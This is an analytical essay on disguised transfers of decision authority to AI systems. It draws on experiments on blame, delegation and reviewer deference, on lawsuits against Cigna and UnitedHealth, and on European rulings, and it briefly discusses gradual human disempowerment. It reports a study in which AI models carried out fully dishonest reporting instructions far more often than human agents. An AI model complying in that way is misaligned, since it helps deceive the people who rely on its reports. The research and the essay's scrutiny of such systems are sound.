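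It is weaker against a disguised transfer, because the Luddites could see the looms they were resisting. Jedlička himself stresses that people react to a technology according to how they interpret it, and an applicant whose letter still carries an official's name has little reason to react. The 15 reviewers who lost their jobs would know about the transfer, so an office that wanted to keep it secret might be better off reducing its staff slowly.

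### Where the comparison with rationing breaks down

Medical rationing starts from a shortage, so some patients will go without however openly anyone decides. Nothing similar forces an office to give up authority, but the office does ration its reviewers' attention, which is scarce. Its budget sets the total hours of attention, a first-order decision, and its sorting system decides which files get them, a second-order one. If the system sends 500 files for full review and labels the other 9,500 "routine", the label may hide a shortage of reviewers, much as "unsuitable" hid a shortage of dialysis machines. By the same test, if the office doubled its staff and the number of routine files fell, although the applications were no more complicated, the label depended on the budget.

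Rationing also has victims, and cases like Coby Howard's can expose it. If the system decides applications exactly as well as the staff did, no applicant is worse off. The public loses, because it controls less than it believes, but no family has a grievance to take to a newspaper. A transfer of authority that works well could therefore stay hidden for longer than most rationing. Once the system starts making mistakes, however, its victims are easier to identify than people killed by soot, because each of them has a refusal letter.

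The gains from a transfer can also differ in kind. Robert weighed a life against money, but if the office's system wrongly refuses fewer people than the staff did, keeping the staff in charge leaves some families without money for food. Supporters can then describe the choice as one between two important values, which people tolerate far better than trading such a value for money. Institutions should therefore have the most reason to hide transfers that only save money, and may well advertise those that prevent mistakes. An office that publicizes its system's accuracy but not its staffing cuts would fit this pattern.

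Machines are also easier to investigate than juries or doctors. An auditor can run the same application twice with one fact changed, and repeat this thousands of times, which nobody could have done with the Seattle committee. This favours openness if the auditor can get access.

The most worrying difference is that authority can accumulate. A hospital that refuses a transplant this year can still perform one next year, but an office that stops deciding cases gradually loses the people who know how to decide them. If 15 percent of its experienced reviewers leave each year and it trains no replacements, 44 percent remain after five years. Kulveit and colleagues think the decline can begin before AI takes over a task, because companies and workers stop investing in skills they expect it to replace. Danaher similarly worries that people who delegate too readily will lose the ability to make moral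 decisions.

In Calabresi and Bobbitt's cycle, a society exposes a method's hidden trade-offs and then replaces the method. It can do this only if it is still able to choose another one. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the usual ways of correcting course could fail if people lose influence. People might then be outraged by the trade-offs but unable to reform the method.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this fear from ordinary delegation, in which people hand over decisions but can still change the rules or take the decisions back. People can keep formal authority after losing effective influence, but they are permanently disempowered only if they also have no realistic way to restore that influence. The welfare office is far from that point, because legislators could vote to pay for 15 more reviewers. It would be closer if every similar office had made the same cuts,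 because there might be nobody left who could train the new reviewers.

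## Experiments on delegation, blame and human sign-off

The welfare office is imaginary, but psychologists and economists have tested parts of its story. Their experiments cover how people feel about machines making moral decisions, who gets the blame when someone delegates, what people ask for when their instructions can be vague, and how well human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes.

### Objections to machine decisions

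The best-known experiments on attitudes are from Bigman and Gray's 2018 paper, *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. Participants read about Jason, a child hit by a car. He would probably be paralysed for life without an operation, but the operation had a 5 percent chance of killing him, and nobody could reach his parents. Some participants read that a doctor decided to operate, and others read that a computer system called HealthComp made that decision. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for the doctor or the computer to make such decisions.

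When Jason died, the doctor's average rating was 2.81 and the computer's was 1.91. In another study he recovered completely, and people still rated the computer lower, at 2.71 compared with 3.43 for the doctor. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because only the first story called the computer "totally lacking in emotional compassion". Bigman and Gray think people object partly because they believe machines can't fully think or feel. But giving HealthComp an expressive voice and having it claim to have emotions did not make it significantly more acceptable.

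Better performance improved people's view of the computer only when they could compare it with a doctor. When both had a 75 percent success rate, 7 percent of participants chose the computer, but when the computer's rate was 95 percent, 72 percent chose it. When other participants rated only one decision-maker each, a higher success rate made no significant difference. They rated an average doctor above an expert machine, by 2.94 to 2.63, though that gap could be due to chance. An office that advertises its system's accuracy might therefore persuade few people unless it also publishes how often its staff make mistakes.

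The choice made by the 72 percent is hard to reconcile with the claim that human authority is sacred, since people aren't supposed to give up a sacred value for a better success rate. The other 28 percent fit the claim better, because they kept the doctor even though this meant 20 more failures in every 100 cases. But some of them may have doubted the numbers.

Newer surveys also find a minority who won't change their minds. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a 2025 working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley, who asked 2,357 American adults about a total of 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with the AI of the time, and 58 percent when they imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply. They still rejected it for clergy, childcare workers and therapists. People also resisted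 AI for fraud examiners despite its ability, and fraud examiners' work is fairly close to that of the welfare office.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that between 6 and 44 percent of Americans opposed AI outright, depending on the application. Most of these opponents indicated that the consequences would not change their minds. People can be wrong about what would change their minds, as Tetlock's survey on organ markets suggests. About a third of the opponents in that survey gave way once he offered enough assurances. But the researchers also measured behaviour, by giving some of the same people a task 75 and 573 days later. Those who had moralized AI more strongly used it less, even when it would have helped them. Each standard deviation increase in moralization went with 42 percent less use.

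Opponents with moral objections usually gave practical reasons for them. A minister who listens only to those reasons might spend years making a system more accurate without reducing the opponents' dislike of it.

A minority of people therefore seem to treat human authority over some decisions as sacred, and the size of that minority depends on the decision. The experiments provide less evidence about outrage, because participants rated how acceptable it was for a machine to decide, not how angry they were at an official who had traded human control for money. Researchers could test outrage directly by rewriting the story of Robert, the hospital administrator, so that he can save $1,000,000 by letting a machine choose transplant patients, and then varying how long he thinks about it.

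People object much less if a human keeps the final say. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's operation, 4 chose the computer, 32 the doctor, and 64 the doctor with advice from the computer. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, is another summary of Friis and Riley's survey. It reports 94 to 96 percent support for AI as an aid to human workers.

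Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks. They distinguished arrangements in which a person leads and the AI helps from those in which the AI leads and asks the person for suggestions or confirmation. People most often preferred to have a person lead, and no task drew an overall preference for full automation. AI has improved enormously since 2019, so people may now prefer full automation for some tasks. The distinction still matters because a welfare office can move from having officials lead to having the AI lead while every letter still carries an official's name.

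Similarly, a participant in *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) would accept an AI system for government eligibility interviews if it only read and screened applications and didn't make decisions. But screening can itself decide the outcome of an application.

People may even prefer a machine if its job sounds like following rules. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral decisions from moral compliance, which means upholding rules that somebody else has made. One of its examples is checking a clothing company's suppliers for forced labour. Across five studies, people rated AI more favourably than humans in compliance roles, mainly because they thought it had no ulterior motives.

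This preference is reasonable when the rule is clear. But suppose the welfare office's rule is to pay applicants in "genuine hardship". If the system decides what counts as genuine, it is making moral decisions, but the office can still say that the system only applies the rules. The preference therefore gives officials an incentive to misdescribe what a system does, though no participant in these studies had to judge whether such a description was true.

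### Passing on the blame

Officials might also want to delegate a decision so that they aren't blamed for it. In 2010 John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber published experiments in which people repeatedly either shared money with a recipient themselves or hired an agent to do it for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher summarize the explanation that the person who delegates feels less responsible and the agent feels he is only carrying out orders.

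Bartling and Fischbacher tested whether other people also excuse the delegator. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. One, the dictator, could divide 20 points equally, 5 each, or unfairly, with 9 each for himself and a second player and 1 each for the two receivers. He could instead let the second player choose between these splits, and that player gained just as much from the unfair one. One receiver, picked at random, could then give up a point to take as many as seven from the others.

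When the second player chose the unfair split, receivers mainly punished that player and barely punished the dictator who had delegated the choice. Dictators seem to have expected this, since they delegated three times as often when receivers could punish as when they couldn't.

Delegating also paid. About 40 percent of the second players chose the unfair split, so a dictator who delegated could expect

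0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6 points

before any punishment. A dictator who chose the unfair split himself started with 9 points, but Bartling and Fischbacher report that delegating was still more profitable on average. Punishment must therefore have cost openly unfair dictators more than 2.4 points each.

In a version with ten rounds, receivers did not punish delegators more as they gained experience, and dictators delegated more and more often. In another version, dictators could only be fair or delegate, which made their motive for delegating rather obvious, but delegating still spared them almost as much of the blame.

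The receivers in these games knew the rules and saw who had delegated. Blame can therefore shift without secrecy, as with the commission on closing military bases.

In the version closest to delegating to a machine, dictators could hand the choice to a die that picked the unfair split 40 percent of the time, the same rate as the human players. They escaped some blame, but less than when they delegated to a person. An AI system isn't much like a die, because it responds to the facts of a case and people may credit it with judgement. If the result carries over to AI, though, an official who wants to avoid blame should prefer a human reviewer to an openly automated decision.

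Having someone else announce a decision can also backfire. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson tell recipients how much money they would get. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for an unfair division if the spokesperson announced it. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news. The spokesperson had no part in the decision, so recipients had less reason to excuse the person who made it.

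Some companies believe that blame can be shifted. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consultancy that offered interim executives to make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leaders could start "untainted". A laboratory game can't show how well this works over a long career or before a parliamentary inquiry with subpoena powers. The main version of their experiment had only 36 dictators, all students, and each point was worth three Swiss francs.

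### Vague instructions

People who delegate must also tell the agent what they want, and asking for something dishonest can be embarrassing. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking is easier when the agent is a machine. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

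| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to specify | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | The number for each roll | About 95% |
| A machine that followed rules | Which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine that learned from examples | Which of three sets of sample reports to train it on | About 50% |
| A machine that pursued a goal | A setting on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

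The results were almost the same in two experiments, with 597 and 801 participants. In the second, people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did.

Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" can hardly miss that they are cheating, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can let the machine misreport the rolls without explicitly telling it to. The gain was small, since an honest person would expect 35 cents from ten rolls and a complete liar would get 60. Apparently most people would cheat for about 25 cents if they didn't have to spell out the dishonest instruction.

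The dial had seven settings, so if only the most accurate one counted as honest, someone who turned it at random would be honest about 14 percent of the time, close to the 15 percent observed. A few participants may also have read "maximize profit" as a setting that the experimenters approved of. The pattern across all the methods is therefore more convincing than the 15 percent alone. But honesty also fell when people wrote explicit rules, which Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation.

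Further experiments suggest that the form of the instruction matters more than whether a machine or a person receives it. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked machines to cheat no more than they asked people to. In a similar experiment about tax, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9 percent of their income on average and human agents to declare 85.0 percent, a small but statistically significant difference.

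Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of instructions to be completely dishonest, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 60 percent in the tax experiment and 95 percent in the die-roll experiment. Newer models have replaced all four that Köbis and colleagues tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. Adding an explicit ban on false reports to the user's instructions reduced compliance more than a general reminder about fairness did.

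Laboratory experiments support the idea that people can get from a machine what they would not openly request. For example, a welfare office director might never write "refuse eligible families when in doubt". Twenty reviewers would read the order, and some might refuse to follow it or show it to a journalist. But the director could choose a setting called "minimize overpayments", which might have much the same effect.

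Die-roll experiments are limited evidence about how public officials behave, however. The participants cheated alone, for their own gain, in a few minutes, whereas a director works with colleagues and lawyers and has a budget to defend. Köbis and colleagues also note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. For example, an auditor who finds the machine's setting can ask who chose it.

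### Reviewers and wrong suggestions

A human reviewer is supposed to catch the machine's errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms using suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80 percent of the mammograms when the suggestion was correct, and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were about 82 and 46 percent. Some radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong category, so the figures for wrong suggestions probably understate how often they disagreed with the machine. But even the most experienced group fell far short of the careful reviewers imagined at the welfare office, who correct 95 of every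 100 planted errors. The radiologists also saw far more errors than a good system would make, and rare errors are presumably easier to miss.

The child-welfare hotline staff handled wrong risk scores better than the radiologists handled wrong suggestions, perhaps because the staff also had the caller's account to go on. Radiologists have the image itself, but reading it is the difficult part, so a confident suggestion may shape what they see in it.

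People don't always defer to machines. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite decades of research on automation in which people sometimes rely on a machine too much and sometimes abandon it after seeing it make a mistake. In some experiments, people follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm, and in others they avoid algorithmic advice.

People can also take a machine's argument seriously without regarding the machine as an authority. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants described how they had made moral decisions after hearing from a reasoning AI model. One had considered an action "categorically wrong" until the model argued that the situation was ambiguous and that saving five people could be right. Yet participants did not generally treat the model as the final authority on morality, and some called its decisions tyrannical. These comments can't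 show how often participants changed their decisions, but they suggest that asking reviewers whether they trust a system is a weak test of whether it influences them.

Reviewers also use AI recommendations differently when they are being watched. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers in the United States to categorize images with AI recommendations. Good feedback from an evaluator could win them a longer contract. When the evaluator could see how much the workers relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often and their work got measurably worse.

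The study used a real, though short, job, so it is better evidence about workplaces than most laboratory tasks. It also shows a problem with using override rates to judge reviewers. If the welfare office praised reviewers for disagreeing with the system, the reviewers would probably disagree more often, but in response to their managers rather than the files.

Even sincere reviewers may not improve on a good AI system's decisions. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) summarizes a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of dozens of experiments. People with AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, and only a few studies found that a team beat both. The experiments varied considerably, and most used AI systems much weaker than today's.

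If this average holds for welfare decisions, keeping a reviewer will make decisions less accurate, and some applicants will wrongly lose their payments as a result. Keeping one could still be worthwhile, because reviewers can explain a decision to the applicant or notice that the rules themselves are unfair, and these experiments don't measure either benefit. But an institution might prefer not to discuss this trade-off. An ineffective human sign-off lets it avoid the discussion, because the institution gets most of the machine's accuracy while appearing to keep human control.

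### The moral crumple zone

Reviewers who can't correct a system may still have to answer for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

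In 2018, for example, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and relied on a safety driver to intervene. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Police said she had been watching a television show on her phone, so she was partly to blame. But the company had given her the dull job of watching a machine that usually needed no help, and people are bad at staying alert in such jobs.

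People can blame someone for an unfair result even when they can see that he had no power to prevent it. Oexl and Grossman (2013) ran a game in which a dictator could make a selfish choice directly or delegate to an intermediary who had only two options, both unfair. Dictators who used the intermediary received less punishment and kept more money. The intermediary received more punishment than when the dictator chose directly.

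This did not happen when the intermediary could only start a random draw between the two unfair outcomes. People seem to have blamed him for choosing, even though his choice couldn't help them. A reviewer at the welfare office who can click "approve" or "return for correction" may therefore be blamed when a clerk who only posts the letters would not be, even if managers leave no time for corrections.

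Human sign-off could therefore be useful to an institution even if it never changes a decision. It provides the human role that most people say they want, and a person who would probably absorb more blame than a machine. None of the experiments studied an institution that kept reviewers for this purpose. The players in Oexl and Grossman's game also knew exactly how little the intermediary could do, whereas an applicant who reads an official's name on a refusal letter cannot know how much time that official had to review the case.

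## Records of AI systems that decide under a human's name

A lawsuit can sometimes show how much time someone had to review a claim before signing the refusal letter. Since 2023, patients and their families have sued two large American health insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, for letting software do what their policies said doctors would do. Neither case has reached trial, and many of the details are still allegations.

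To tell who holds real authority in such a case, one would want to know who formally decided, what the system did, how long a person spent on the decision, how often people overruled the system, and what the institution told the public. None of the records described here contains all five pieces of information.

### Cigna's PxDx

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier. PxDx is essentially a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If a test doesn't match the diagnosis on the claim, the software marks the claim for refusal. A medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims, then signs the refusal. The matching doesn't need modern AI, and a spreadsheet could probably do much of it.

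According to internal records that the reporters saw, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 refusals.

Before PxDx, Cigna had paid many of these claims without reviewing them. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, explained that reviewing a cheap claim cost more than paying it. A refusal normally went through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as the test itself. PxDx therefore moved authority from the patients' doctors, whose orders Cigna used to pay for, to the people who wrote the list. It took little from Cigna's own doctors,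 who had hardly been deciding these claims.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage. It estimated that this would let it refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. A careful review of each claim would have used up most or all of that saving. Even five minutes of a doctor's time on each of the 300,000 claims in 2022 would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of nearly 80 full-time doctors for two months. Muney said that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

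It is unclear how often the doctors overruled the list, because nobody has published the number of flagged claims they decided to pay. Former Cigna doctors said that the figures on the company's monthly scorecards were all refusals. Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5 percent to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. One case doesn't show how often the list was wrong, and neither would a low appeal rate, since many people will pay a few hundred dollars to avoid an argument.

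Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine tests, and that nobody goes untreated because Cigna reviews these claims after patients have had their care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document setting out both sides' positions, Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a refusal, and that its letters gave patients the reason and explained how to appeal. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

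Cigna has a reasonable point, because a doctor doesn't need to open a patient's file to see that a diagnosis code is missing from a list. But if the code settles the matter, the list determines the outcome before the doctor signs, and the signature adds very little.

The main ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). On a motion to dismiss, a judge has to assume that most of the plaintiffs' allegations are true. On that basis, the judge reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't oversee the algorithm, and held that Cigna could not keep its promise of a decision by a medical director by having an algorithm decide while the director "pushes the button". He did not find that Cigna's doctors had spent 1.2 seconds on a request. He considered what the doctor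 did and not just whose name was on the letter, but other courts don't have to follow his reading.

The court's one important finding on evidence favoured Cigna. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. No such letters existed for three of the six plaintiffs, and those three offered no contrary evidence, so the court found that PxDx had not handled their claims. It also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

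The complaint also contradicted itself by accusing Cigna of using a secret algorithm while saying that one plaintiff's refusal letter had mentioned PxDx. Cigna may therefore have told some patients that the process existed, but that is different from telling them that nobody would open their file. Even a letter that lists every code correctly can leave a patient believing that a doctor has considered the case.

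According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The two sides proposed March 2027 as the deadline for filing arguments about whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court's existing schedule set the trial for November 2027.

If ProPublica's account is right, PxDx was a disguised transfer. Patients got letters signed by a doctor, but Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. A former executive who helped to conceive the programme said that he and others thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone". But he also said that Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea, and someone whose lawyers say that a signature counts as a review may sincerely call it one. PxDx is the clearest case of disguise among these records, but no court has found that it was a disguised transfer.

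### UnitedHealth and naviHealth

In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used software called nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care. The software forecasts how much care a patient will need, including how many days in a nursing facility. Such a forecast can influence a decision without anyone treating it as the decision. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance through which many older Americans get their Medicare benefits. In July 2019 naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, began managing care for some patients on these plans after they left hospital, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it the following year.

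UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a division of authority. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities. They may approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. UnitedHealth calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps people plan.

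Even if all of this is accurate, a forecast could affect which cases the doctors see. Suppose nH Predict forecasts that a patient will be ready to go home on Friday. A coordinator who would otherwise have approved another week might refer the case to a medical director that day. The doctor might review the file carefully but never see the cases of patients with longer predicted stays.

The news site STAT reported that managers went further and set a target. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, which summarizes that report, internal documents showed that clinical staff were supposed to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. For a 20-day stay, that is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgement. If it applied to the average, a coordinator could still keep one patient for 30 days and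 discharge another after 10. The software would then have controlled the total amount of care, a first-order decision, and staff would have decided who got it.

The time that doctors spent is harder to establish. UnitedHealth's figures imply about 16 coordinators for each medical director. If every coordinator referred one case a day, a medical director working eight hours could spend about half an hour on each case. If every coordinator referred five, the director would have six minutes per case. The number of referrals therefore matters much more than the rule that only doctors can refuse.

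The best-known number in the case is an allegation by the plaintiffs, who say that UnitedHealth uses a model it knows "has a 90% error rate", as quoted in Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). The figure comes from appeals. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90 percent of refused claims were reversed on appeal, along with more than 80 percent of refused requests for prior authorization (approval in advance), according to Zachary's *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (2026). Social media posts were still presenting the error rate as breaking news in September 2026, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

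The reversal rate on appeal can differ greatly from the error rate across all refusals, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. If patients appeal 100 of 10,000 refusals and win 90, at least 90 refusals, or 0.9 percent, were wrong. The 9,900 refusals that nobody appealed could all have been right or all wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.9 to 99.9 percent. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but very ill people may give up on strong cases too. If UnitedHealth is right that doctors make every refusal, the reversals are evidence of mistakes by the doctors as well as the software, and are still a reason to worry about the reviews.

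In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept the contract claims because UnitedHealth had stated in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The remaining dispute is whether UnitedHealth described its decision-makers truthfully.

UnitedHealth asked to limit discovery at first to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over documents about nH Predict's goals and whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records showing how much it expected to save by buying naviHealth, how it assessed and paid the staff who recommend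 care, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the software. It doesn't have to produce the source code. The court did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

These documents could help show whether UnitedHealth disguised any shift from doctors' judgement to naviHealth's forecasts or drifted into it without noticing. If executives bought naviHealth expecting its forecasts to replace doctors' judgement, their plans should record that somewhere. UnitedHealth's resistance to disclosing the documents is weak evidence of anything, because large companies routinely resist expensive demands for documents. The company also said it did not oppose disclosing how naviHealth used nH Predict.

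The court's order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. This is a finding by congressional staff, not just an allegation, but it can't show that the software caused the increase, because UnitedHealth brought in a new contractor with new staff at the same time.

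Comparing refusals across types of facility could help separate the effect of the forecast from that of the new management. According to a sworn statement from the company, naviHealth also manages care in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, but doesn't use nH Predict there. If refusals rose just as fast in those hospitals, the new management was probably responsible. If they rose much faster in nursing facilities, the forecast would seem more important, although the patients differ too. The court denied the plaintiffs documents about policies at the other hospitals because UnitedHealth doesn't use the software there, but that is also why those hospitals would be a useful comparison.

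UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the central allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given the plaintiffs until that month to disclose their experts on class certification.

The record is not yet enough to classify this case. Perhaps the medical directors decide just as UnitedHealth says and have kept their authority. Managers may have known that staff were following the forecast and called it a support tool anyway. Or the doctors may sincerely believe that they decide while deferring to the forecast, as many radiologists did in the laboratory.

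### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has mostly paid for treatment without requiring doctors to get permission first. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began to change this in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, CMS hires technology companies that use AI to help check whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules. The treatments include skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and a type of keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. A doctor who doesn't ask for permission in advance faces a review before Medicare pays.

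CMS announced all of this publicly, including the use of AI. It also said that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make every decision that a request fails to meet Medicare's rules. WISeR is therefore open about the technology but isn't an open transfer of authority over refusals. It transfers none of that authority if the clinicians really decide, but if they merely sign what the software recommends, it is a case of disguise or drift, depending on who knows this is happening.

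CMS pays the companies a share of the money they save Medicare, adjusted for their performance on quality measures. Critics reasonably worry that this rewards refusals. But a company that gave its clinicians only a few seconds per review could not use Cigna's excuse that a proper review would cost more than the claim, because these treatments cost much more than a blood test. If a company keeps 10 percent of the saving when it refuses a $20,000 treatment, it earns $2,000, which would pay for several hours of a doctor's time.

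The model is less than a year old, and counts of refusals or complaints about delays can't establish who makes the decisions. CMS could find out fairly easily, since it writes the companies' contracts. It could require the companies to record how long each clinician has a file open and how often clinicians overrule a recommendation to refuse. It could also slip in cases with known errors, as in the test proposed for the welfare office.

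CMS's promise covers only refusals. A system that approves a treatment without a clinician has authority over public money, but patients who get what they asked for are unlikely to object. This fits the idea that people want a human to be responsible mainly for decisions that hurt someone.

### The SCHUFA judgment

European judges have considered a different arrangement, in which one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells this score to banks. After a lender turned her down, a woman called OQ in the court papers asked SCHUFA for her data and demanded that it delete some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculates scores. It refused to say how it weighted each piece of information, because it considered the weights a trade secret,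 and said that its customers made the decisions.

This left OQ with nobody to question, because the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA could say it had not refused her anything. The arrangement resembles the hospital where a board, a department head and a surgeon each decide part of what happens to Johnny.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumer loans in almost all cases when the score is too low. The judges worried that people would otherwise lose their legal protection because one company calculated the score and another decided on the loan.

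Following the score in "almost all" cases doesn't prove that a lender defers to it, and neither does a low override rate, since the score may simply be accurate. But the ruling's test is how strongly the lender relied on the score, which is a better test than whether an employee approved the refusal. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers consider the score important but not usually decisive on its own. Those customers may be right, though the judgment also gave them good reason to say so.

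SCHUFA's scores are notorious in Germany, and nobody had hidden them. SCHUFA described its score as preparation for somebody else's decision, and it may have believed this. The record therefore doesn't show whether the companies knowingly misdescribed who decided or drifted into doing so, but the court could protect borrowers without settling that question.

The EU's Court of Justice strengthened the protection for people subject to automated decisions in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. A company that makes an automated decision must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the person can understand. If the company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator must see the information and weigh the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

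### Laws that reserve decisions for people

The SCHUFA ruling interprets Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 is one of several rules that reserve some decisions for people, though these rules require quite different things of the person.

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects may not rest solely on automated processing, unless a contract makes this necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents |
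| Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Organizations may automate most such decisions, but must let people contest them and obtain human intervention |
| California Health and Safety Code, section 1367.01 | Only a competent licensed health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and since 2025 the law has expressly barred AI tools from doing so |
| Texas law on insurers' reviews, 2025 | An automated system may not make a refusal, even partly |
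| Arizona law on insurers' reviews, in force since July 2026 | A medical director must personally review each refusal on medical grounds and use independent judgement |
| Federal guidance for Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Insurers may use software to predict a length of stay, but may not end care because of the prediction alone |

The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to give companies a reason to add a person who does nothing. European data protection authorities anticipated this, and their guidance requires more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

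Uber drivers in the Netherlands went to court after the company deactivated their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said employees in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but in 2023 the appeal court decided that the employees' part was little more than symbolic. Unlike the rulings against Cigna and UnitedHealth so far, the appeal court's ruling was a judgment on the evidence. It still doesn't prove a disguised transfer, since Uber's managers may have thought the reviews were real. The courts' disagreement also shows how hard it is to judge a review from the outside.

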